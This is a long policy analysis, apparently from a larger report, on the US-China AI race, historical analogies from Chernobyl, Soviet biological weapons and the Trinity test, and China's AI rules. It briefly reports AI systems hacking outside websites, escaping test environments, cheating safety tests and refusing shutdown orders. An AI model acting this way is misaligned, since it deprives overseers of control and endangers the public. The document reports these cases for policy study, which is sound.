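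In the rest of his argument, Abiri disputes three assumptions behind the sacrifice: that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that arriving first makes a country safer. His evidence on the second comes mostly from other industries. He cites car makers under Californian emissions rules, drug approvals, and British financial start-ups that raised more money after testing their products under a regulator's supervision, though those start-ups may have been stronger to begin with. He also presents a survey of investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets. None of this evidence shows how long a serious safety test would delay a frontier model.

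On the first assumption, he reports that the best American model's lead on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If rivals catch up within months, he argues, a country that sacrifices safety for speed takes on lasting risks for a brief advantage. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson in June 2026, when he praised a new Chinese model and said that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). A short lead makes winning worth less, but a country could also lose it by delaying a few months. Which matters more depends on what a country could do with a few months' lead.

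### How far behind China is

The smallest estimates of the gap come from comparing models' scores. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, supposedly the lowest on record. China Daily is state-owned and has an interest in reporting such news, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

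The American lead looks more substantial when measured in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, judged that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June 2026 performed about as well overall as an American one from December 2025.

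Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese developers train for the public tests, perhaps unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI reported a widening gap while a private index showed a fairly steady one, and suggests that the agency may have a political agenda.

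The gap between the best Chinese and American models also changes quickly. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one 65. A recent change in how the index works accounts for some of the difference.

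Even at its peak, Kimi K3 was much weaker than the strongest American models at hacking, an ability that matters for both military power and catastrophic risk. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The American advantage is larger in computing power. In a 2025 estimate cited by Abiri, the think tank RAND put US AI computing capacity at about ten times China's. The best Chinese chips are also well behind. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running a trained model, according to Tom's Hardware. Peak speeds exaggerate the practical difference because memory and software also limit a chip's performance,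 but Nvidia leads on memory too.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have found ways around the restrictions, including smuggling chips and renting computers in South-East Asia. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

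The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give companies based in China, or in about twenty other restricted countries, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that report on their use. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, remain barred from China.

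Rivalry alone didn't determine the timing of US restrictions. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions linked to a Singaporean Nvidia customer for fear of a "blow up" in relations with China. The White House wanted both a trade truce and a technological lead, and for a time it may have put the truce first.

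### Why the country behind might ask for limits

Given these figures, Beijing may have a reason to call for restraint that is unrelated to its form of government. If China is seven months behind and both countries agree to build nothing more capable than today's best American model, American developers would have to stop immediately, while Chinese developers could continue for seven months and close the gap. A shared ceiling on computing power would also constrain the United States more, because it has ten times as much. A country that is behind and short of chips therefore gains when everyone slows down, even if its leaders aren't worried about AI.

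Not every limit on AI would help China. An agreement that kept each country at its present level would make China's disadvantage permanent, and Beijing has warned against international rules that might contain its progress. A government that cared only about its position in the race would ask for limits on the leader and oppose limits on countries that are catching up.

Such a government also wouldn't slow down alone, since it would fall further behind. This fits Drexel and Kelley's claim that challengers take more risks. A country that trails could call for shared restraint at summits while its companies skimp on safety at home. CAISI found that the Chinese model it tested answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did. But the company may simply have spent less on safeguards, so the result isn't evidence of what the government wanted.

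A government's position in the AI race can also lead it to make sacrifices that have nothing to do with caution. The Chinese government has told companies to avoid Nvidia's hardware, including chips that the US government would have let them buy. It gave up computing power to build up Chinese chip makers, so that the country could go faster later.

### Self-interest in not racing

The desire for military power, growth and revenue becomes a reason to hold back if leaders believe that the winner of a reckless race would lose control of its own AI. Abiri makes this point in warning that deregulation would lead states to deploy systems nobody can control. A selfish government could therefore accept limits without trusting its rival's values or caring about the rest of the world.

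Believing that AI is dangerous isn't enough to make someone favour restraint, however. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI could gravely threaten American security within two or three years, but also that a pause would give power to adversaries. Wen Gao, despite his 2021 warning about self-improving AI, wrote in the party's main newspaper in 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. These views can be consistent, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous may still want his own side to build it first if he expects the other side to go ahead anyway and to be less careful. The danger gives leaders a reason for restraint only if they think that their own victory would be about as risky as their rival's, or that the rival would stop too.

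Regime type still matters because how leaders respond to these incentives depends on what they believe about the risk, and the form of government affects which warnings reach them. The American and Chinese governments could therefore choose to deploy AI at different speeds even if they wanted the same things.

### What would happen if China took the lead

If Beijing calls for restraint because China is behind in the AI race, those calls should fade once China is ahead, even under the same party and leader. American officials should become more interested in shared limits at about the same time. If Beijing calls for restraint because the party fears losing control, the calls should continue, and China should start holding back its own best models once it no longer has an American model to catch up with.

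No one has yet seen how the two governments would act if China took the lead. On Epoch AI's measure, China has not led at any point since 2023, so all its recent warnings about frontier AI came while it was behind. It came closest in July 2026, when Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) announced the end of the American advantage. Chinese officials were still warning about AI in September, but by then Kimi K3 had slipped down the rankings. Neither government had much time to conclude that China had taken the lead, and the hacking tests gave both a reason to think it hadn't.

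Xi warned of unprecedented risks from AI in April 2025, two months after the American lead over China on Chatbot Arena had fallen to 1.7%. If calls for caution simply rose and fell with that lead, Xi should have said less about danger by then, but a single speech is weak evidence either way.

China delaying a powerful model of its own while still behind, without asking America for anything in return, would be more informative, because a government that cared only about its place in the race would have no reason to do that. In America, one case already fits poorly with the view that rivalry always pushes governments to deploy fast. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest model, and the company switched it off for everyone. The government lifted its restrictions less than three weeks later, after technology executives complained that unpredictable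 rules would cost America its lead. Rivalry may have shortened the interruption, but it did not prevent the leading country from restricting one of its own best models.

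## How did the two kinds of government handle earlier dangerous technologies?

AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so nobody knows how either kind of government would respond to one, but older technologies offer some evidence. The public learned of the Chernobyl accident within days, and governments then had to decide fairly openly what to do about nuclear power. Governments made decisions about biological weapons and the first atomic bomb mostly in secret, while competing with a rival, which is closer to how a government might decide whether to build a dangerous AI.

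### Reactor building after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the fallout spread across much of Europe. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied what happened to reactor building afterwards in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They counted 15 countries as democracies because each scored at least 8 out of 10 for 1985 on Polity IV, an older index of democracy. Those 15 countries had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

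For each country and year, they measured the net change in the number of operating reactors, and fitted an equation of this form:

change in reactors = β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + controls + a constant for each country

The number β is the average change in yearly growth after the accident. Their estimates depend on the controls:

| Controls | Democracies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
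| None beyond the country constants | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Income per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| A separate time trend for each country | −1.01 | −0.30 |

All of these except the +0.01 are statistically distinguishable from zero. With controls, the decline in democracies was about 3.4 to 4.3 times as large as elsewhere. But democracies had been building more than twice as fast, so relative to each group's average rate of building, their decline was only about one and a half to two times as large.

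The timing is a bigger problem. The reactors due to open in 1987 had been ordered many years earlier, so new decisions to order fewer can't explain a sudden drop in 1986. Delays to half-built reactors could explain some of it. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier summary of the research, attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had halted the growth of the American fleet in 1979. Makarin and colleagues reply in effect that the number of operating American reactors kept rising until 1986. Both accounts could be partly right, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then but were still finishing old orders. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats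 Chernobyl as one of several causes of the industry's stagnation.

The estimates may also change, because Makarin, in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress*, promises a major revision. For now, they support the modest claim that democracies slowed down more than other countries after a visible accident, though Chernobyl probably caused less of the slowdown than the raw figures suggest.

### Voters and fossil-fuel companies

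Elected leaders had to answer to frightened voters. Fallout from Chernobyl reached some parts of Sweden and missed others. Mehic (2023) used this variation to measure the fallout's political effect in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, he found that voters in areas with heavy fallout were more likely to support the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988.

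Businesses that stood to gain from public fear of nuclear power added to its effect on politics. Makarin and colleagues matched donations from American fossil-fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress were no less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money. Afterwards, they voted against it more often when they received more, especially when the result was close. Fossil-fuel donations also rose by about 40% relative to those of other companies in the 1986 election cycle, although this estimate is imprecise. More fossil-fuel companies gave money, but those that gave did not clearly give more.

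The draft reports a similar pattern in newspapers. A newspaper where fossil-fuel companies had twice the share of the sample's large-company advertising before Chernobyl increased its anti-nuclear articles by over 20% more than one with half that share. The companies didn't buy extra advertisements after the accident, so if they influenced coverage, it was probably because editors didn't want to upset existing advertisers. Neither result proves that money changed anyone's mind. For example, companies may have donated to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power.

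The British evidence separates fear from self-interest more clearly. Coal-mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs). After Chernobyl, these MPs increased their anti-nuclear speeches by about 0.13 a month relative to other MPs, when the average for all MPs was 0.02. They didn't talk more about health in general, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. Most of the rise came in 1987, around a general election, when the accident was no longer news. The MPs seem to have been protecting coal more than responding to safety concerns. However, Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so the speeches don't show that the unions changed policy.

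Some of what looked like caution in democracies was therefore an industry defending its sales. The same could happen after an AI accident, because in a democracy businesses and workers threatened by AI can lobby the government, as can people who fear a catastrophe. Lobbying by those businesses and workers could slow AI down, but it might not target the most dangerous systems.

The nuclear slowdown also increased the danger from aging reactors. Democracies still needed electricity, so operators kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. In a draft paper, Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older relative to reactors elsewhere, and its predicted risk of an accident rose too. Newer designs are much safer, with 3 to 60 core damage events per 100 million reactor-years according to the draft, compared with about 1,000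 for the older generation.

These risk predictions use only a reactor's age and generation, so they treat the Chernobyl type, which only the Soviet Union and its allies used, as no more dangerous than a Western reactor of the same age and generation. They therefore show that democracies missed out on safer reactors, but not that democracies' reactors were more dangerous than Soviet ones. The researchers also couldn't estimate how many meltdowns the world avoided by building fewer reactors.

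Coal and gas replaced much of the missing nuclear power, and the draft estimates that the extra air pollution cost 318 million years of life. A later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), raises this to 380 million. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their estimate literally. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) calls the underlying health index somewhat high, but still argues the nuclear slowdown killed many more people than the accident did.

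A freeze on new AI models could do similar harm if it left people using older, less safe ones. The comparison is limited because a company can withdraw an AI model in a day, as Anthropic did in June 2026, while a country can't switch off a large part of its electricity supply.

### Soviet secrecy about the accident

The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling people who lived near the Chernobyl plant about the 1986 accident, according to Makarin and colleagues. By the time Soviet news acknowledged the accident on 28 April, Swedish monitors had detected the radiation and traced it to the Soviet Union.

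Soviet officials disagreed about whether to warn the public. Geist (2014), in *Political Fallout*, used Ukrainian archives to show that the civil defence organisation called for prompt warnings and evacuation. The Communist Party and the KGB, the security service, worried more about the threat to their legitimacy than about public health. An 8 May circular to party propagandists, to be destroyed after reading, said that the public was getting full and prompt information. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not address the country on television until 14 May.

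Officials' ignorance of the danger made the secrecy worse. The working radiation meters at the plant could only measure up to 1,000 microroentgens an hour, and the KGB reported that figure as the maximum radiation level. The true level was about 10,000 times higher, so leaders who relied on these reports would have badly underestimated the danger. In early 1983, before the accident, ministry officials had noted problems of "reliability and safety" at nuclear plants, but they considered only the cost of shutting reactors for repairs, not the harm an accident could do.

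This supports Drexel and Kelley's claim that closed states hide bad news. But the Chernobyl disaster was too big to hide, and the Soviet authorities did learn something from it. Engineers studied and upgraded every Chernobyl-type reactor to correct the design flaws. Concealment also hurt the government politically. GZERO Media (2026) says it shattered public faith in glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness. A ruling party that expects to lose public trust in this way has a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide them better.

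### A ban on biological weapons

The United States announced on 25 November 1969 that it would end its offensive biological weapons programme. It then destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. American officials invited Soviet ministers to visit. The Soviet response was "dismissive, disdainful", according to slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

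Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union removed on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its programme. The expanded programme broke the treaty from the moment it took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg describes 40 to 50 facilities, with spare capacity to start producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order.

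On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and hid the cause until the 1990s. People in the city didn't know about the weapons plant, so they could not demand its closure. Fallout from Chernobyl was later detected in Sweden, but the Sverdlovsk spores did not spread that far, so the government could keep blaming the meat.

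The director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, but documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that Soviet officials chose to continue the cover-up. As many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, American and British officials asked Moscow to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed, while his military regularly lied to him. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure.

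The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union promised to do the same but built up its arsenal instead. Writers who distrust agreements with closed states often cite this case because it seems to show a closed state exploiting an open state's restraint. Soviet leaders who broke the promise were much less likely to be exposed by reporters, legislators or former staff than an American president would have been.

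But the Soviets could only have knowingly exploited American restraint if they believed it was real. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, mentions a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief. From 1965 they fed the Soviets false information about American weapons research, and after the 1969 announcement a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, when it stopped. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

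It is unclear how much this mattered. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false information had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He adds that internal Soviet documents from 1986 to 1992 do not mention the false information, but this is weak evidence because they were written at least 14 years after the decision. He and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

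If Soviet officials did think the Americans were cheating, they would have seen their own programme as a way to keep up. A government that hides its own weapons programmes may readily assume that others do too, and the treaty provided no inspections that might have corrected the mistake. For AI, this possibility is more worrying than a state simply exploiting its rival's restraint, because it means that a state can slow down without its rivals believing it.

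The United States also gave up less by ending its biological weapons programme than it would by halting frontier AI. It lost little military power because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It had not been especially careful before then, either. Leitenberg notes that before 1969 the United States had already begun nearly every line of research that the Soviets pursued after 1972.

### Would the first atomic bomb ignite the air?

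During the Second World War, the United States took a secret risk of its own. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse. If fusion released heat faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

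Another physicist, Hans Bethe, calculated that the gas would lose heat, mostly as radiation, much faster than fusion could replace it. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the bomb programme, accepted this conclusion and carried out the Trinity bomb test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a report dated 1946. They judged that the air would not ignite, but still recommended more work on the question.

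The scientists took the danger seriously, and they were right about the physics. But a handful of people decided in secret, for everyone on Earth, that the remaining risk was small enough. The public and most of Congress knew nothing about the bomb, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The United States was a democracy, but voters, legislators and reporters can't restrain a project they don't know about.

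The work had begun out of fear that Germany might build a bomb first, and many of the scientists joined for that reason. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German project was far behind, and Germany surrendered two months before the test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he believed that the Germans had no bomb, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, which gave the project a new purpose.

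A small piece of evidence about how a dictator saw a similar danger comes from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. He wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of setting the Earth on fire. This would fit the theory that authoritarian rulers fear what they can't control. But Speer wrote decades later and had reason to improve his reputation, and Germany had more practical reasons not to attempt a bomb, including the cost and the years it would take.

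Trinity shows that a democracy at war will accept a risk its own experts have described as potentially fatal to everyone, once they say the chance is tiny. It offers less guidance on how a government should judge the danger from AI. Bethe could calculate that the atmosphere would lose heat faster than fusion could produce it, but nobody has a comparable equation for whether an advanced AI would escape human control.

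### Visible accidents and secret risks

These cases suggest that a state's form of government affects its response to a visible accident more than its willingness to take secret risks to beat a rival. After Chernobyl, frightened citizens put pressure on democratic governments through elections, newspapers and lobbying. The public couldn't use these means to slow the Manhattan Project because it didn't know the project existed.

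Soviet history supports the point about visible accidents. The country's nuclear industry remained stable until the late 1980s, when its expansion was ended by the combined effects of Chernobyl and political liberalisation, which gave people more freedom to object.

The United States gave up its biological weapons, while the Soviet Union promised to do the same but secretly expanded its programme. The United States had run an offensive programme for more than two decades before that, so both the democracy and the authoritarian state were willing to take the risk. They differed in how easily they could continue after promising to stop. A closed state can probably hide a broken promise for longer, which matters for any agreement on AI.

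Several democracies stuck with nuclear power after Chernobyl. France, which had the second-largest fleet in 1985, kept opening reactors into the 1990s. It has little oil or coal of its own, which fits Qian's finding that democracies slowed down more where they had large fossil-fuel reserves. The study classifies South Korea and Taiwan as non-democracies because of their 1985 scores, but both became democratic soon afterwards. South Korea kept building reactors, while Taiwan's elected government committed in 2016 to phasing out nuclear power, and the island's last reactor closed in 2025.

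Ukraine is the most striking exception, because the accident happened there. Ukrainians held enormous anti-nuclear protests in 1989, under Soviet rule, partly as a way to oppose Moscow. After independence they could vote, but the country was poor and desperately short of energy, and it kept its reactors. These came to supply more than half of its electricity, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. According to a Kennan Institute blog post, countries near Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of the disaster than some countries further away.

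Democracy gave opponents of nuclear power a chance to stop it, but they tended to lose where the country had no good substitute. The United States could turn to coal and gas in 1986. A government that believes only advanced AI can protect it from a rival would be more like Ukraine, and even a frightening accident might not persuade its voters to give up the technology.

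## What has China's government done about AI risk?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly warned about losing control of AI, apparently for the first time. But China's binding AI rules deal mostly with forbidden speech and harm to consumers, and companies can legally ignore most official documents that discuss catastrophe. This began to change late in the year, when officials were preparing a compulsory safety standard for AI agents and an export control on the most capable models.

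### What Chinese leaders have said

China's foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The ministry supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligent AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after publishing the initiative. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee, called for an oversight system that Sheehan took to be about large-scale threats to the public. A year later, the foreign ministry issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which asked for a widely recognised safety framework but, like the earlier texts, did not oblige China to give anything up.

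Xi went further on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) makes four main points, the second of which is about risk. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The rest of the speech was mostly about growth and cooperation. He praised open-source AI as a rare, historic opportunity, promised developing countries 5,000 training places, and objected to governments that define national security too broadly.

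In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be *kekong*, or controllable. That word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xi has now also used *shikong*, or loss of control, which most naturally means an AI system running out of control. Arcesati knows of no earlier time he applied that word to AI specifically, though he raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January.

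She still doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that defined human control much more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement and power in an age of AI. Xi may have meant control in this broad sense, control over models that could copy themselves to another server, or both.

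In September, several American researchers warned that AI might kill everyone. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated the government's message that countries should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

### Which documents companies must obey

China's written rules are harder to dismiss than speeches, but they differ a good deal in legal force and in the risk they address.

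| Measure | Must companies obey it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | Political |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Deception, including political rumours |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | Nearly thirty risks, some catastrophic |
| Rules on human-like AI services (2026) | Yes | Harm to users |
| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | Mostly guidance | Security failures and agents that act improperly |
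| Agent safety standard (begun July 2026) | Yes, once finished | The same |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | Many risks, some catastrophic |
| Export controls on advanced AI (October 2026) | Still a draft, but companies must already register exports | Misuse abroad and loss of technology |

### How a chatbot reaches the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which it issued with six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. The figures for the tests below come from 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

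1. It works out whether the measures apply. They cover services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public in China. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt.
2. It checks its training data. Under requirements in force since November 2025, at least 96% of the material must count as safe. Unsafe material includes anything about subverting the state, along with violence, discrimination and the unlawful use of people's images.
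3. It tests the model with questions meant to draw out forbidden answers. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. If the service could shape public opinion, the company carries out a security assessment and files its algorithm with the regulator, which reviews it before launch.
5. It keeps removing forbidden content after launch. Regulators took down about 960,000 illegal or harmful items in three months.

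The aim is mainly political. The measures tell providers to uphold "socialist core values", and their list of banned content opens with material that incites people to subvert state power. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, says in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that the official review exists mainly to check that models obey China's content controls. The list also covers terrorism, so a model that helped a terrorist would break the rules, but the procedure is much better suited to censoring content than to preventing a catastrophe.

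The pass mark is one reason. If a model answers 5% of dangerous questions, and each answer is independent of the others, someone who asks 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Deleting a forbidden essay can still help after a few people have read it, but deleting instructions for making a pathogen does little good once the wrong person has them.

The exemption in step 1 matters more because the 2023 measures would not apply if a Chinese model hacked into outside websites before its release, as American models did in the summer of 2026.

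Even so, China now has a regulator that examines models before the public can use them, and staff who know how to test them. Officials could add questions about pathogens or hacking to the tests without building a new system. Companies might not resist much, since Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the current requirements. Their involvement also suggests that Chinese regulators, though part of an authoritarian government, often negotiate with companies before imposing rules.

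### Labels and artificial companions

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI-made content to carry both a label that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's data. The labels make fraud harder and help officials trace political rumours. They do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, because labelling a model's output doesn't limit what the model can do.

In April 2026, five government departments issued rules on human-like AI services, which are chatbots that imitate a person, often as a friend or romantic partner. The rules took effect in July. People's Daily's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that providers must assess the security of their services and file their algorithms, much as they do under the 2023 measures. Officials want to stop these chatbots from leading lonely or depressed users to self-harm or suicide,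 which is a danger to individuals rather than to the party or the world.

The rules seem to affect companies. When Sacks visited China that summer, many technology firms told her they were worried about complying, and some had removed their AI agents from app stores to be safe. She thinks these rules go further than Western ones. China's rules show that its government will let companies lose a product to protect users, at least when the product isn't important to the race with the United States.

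### Catastrophe in the voluntary frameworks

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk in most detail in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's main AI standards committee writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The committee has published a version every September since 2024. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in the 2024 version, the committee could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In version 2.0 a year later, the committee added that a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence might come first.

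Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The framework's drafters warn that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that extremists might obtain it through models that look up documents before they answer. They propose keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data.

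To guard against loss of control, the drafters want humans to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's operation. For extreme situations, they suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control", a way to shut the system down at once. That would help if an AI malfunctioned where its operators could reach it, but much less in the scenario that worries the drafters most, because any copies the AI had made of itself elsewhere would keep running.

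The drafters also express concern about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and change it, so criminals could train a malicious version. The drafters propose only one remedy, assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others, and Sheehan and Singer find it unsatisfying.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant mainly for a Chinese audience, although both versions call for international cooperation and the committee published an official English translation. The committee released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though world leaders were meeting at the United Nations a week later. It also quickly began turning the framework into technical standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of the standards needed, and ten days after version 2.0,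 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

Their argument is good, and it makes the framework better evidence than a speech. But the framework doesn't show how much the leadership cares about the extreme risks, because Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty dangers, and Sheehan and Singer expect political content to stay at the top of the list.

Version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework came out on 14 September 2026. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, writes that it focuses more on agents and robots. He says it isn't mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes a section on real cases, including models that cheated in safety tests and refused orders to shut down. The framework lists these alongside threats to the state's ideology and "cognitive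 warfare". It also counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk in their own right. Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, so the term can cover a wide range of risks.

The Cyberspace Administration is also linked to a frontier AI risk report from the same month. Sacks writes that a reader could mistake it for an American or European safety memo. The report covers risks from attacks on power, transport and hospitals to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and it recommends testing systems before deployment.

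### Rules for agents

Officials have started to move from advice to binding rules on AI agents. In May 2026 three central agencies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and undoing improper behaviour by their agents, and for users to keep the final say over what an agent does. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while developers in low-risk fields will regulate themselves.

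A national standard followed in June, giving AI agents a common system of identities (Anews, *China designing identity management system for AI agents*, 2026). If an agent does damage, investigators could use its identity to find out whose it was. The standard serves growth as well as safety, because companies can build products faster with standard parts.

The most important of these measures, a set of basic safety requirements for AI agents that serve the public, is still unfinished. The national standards authority approved work on it in July, and every provider will have to meet the requirements. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026) calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. The standard reflects a shift in reasoning, since it assumes that the danger now comes from AI's actions as well as from what it says. It covers risks such as agents misusing tools, exceeding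 their permissions or drifting from the user's intent. Regulators would use it to decide which products may enter the market.

China Mobile, a state-owned phone company with its own commercial interests in AI, is one of the standard's three lead drafters. Yi also describes the standard as a way for China to gain influence over international rules, so safety is not its only purpose.

Another official project, a safety benchmark for large models that the government began building in July, looks less relevant to catastrophe. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it addresses concerns such as data leaks and false answers. But senior regulators also worry about more serious failures. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace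 Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Such escapes had just happened in the United States, where developers had made them public, so Chinese officials were learning from another country's accidents.

### A draft export control on frontier models

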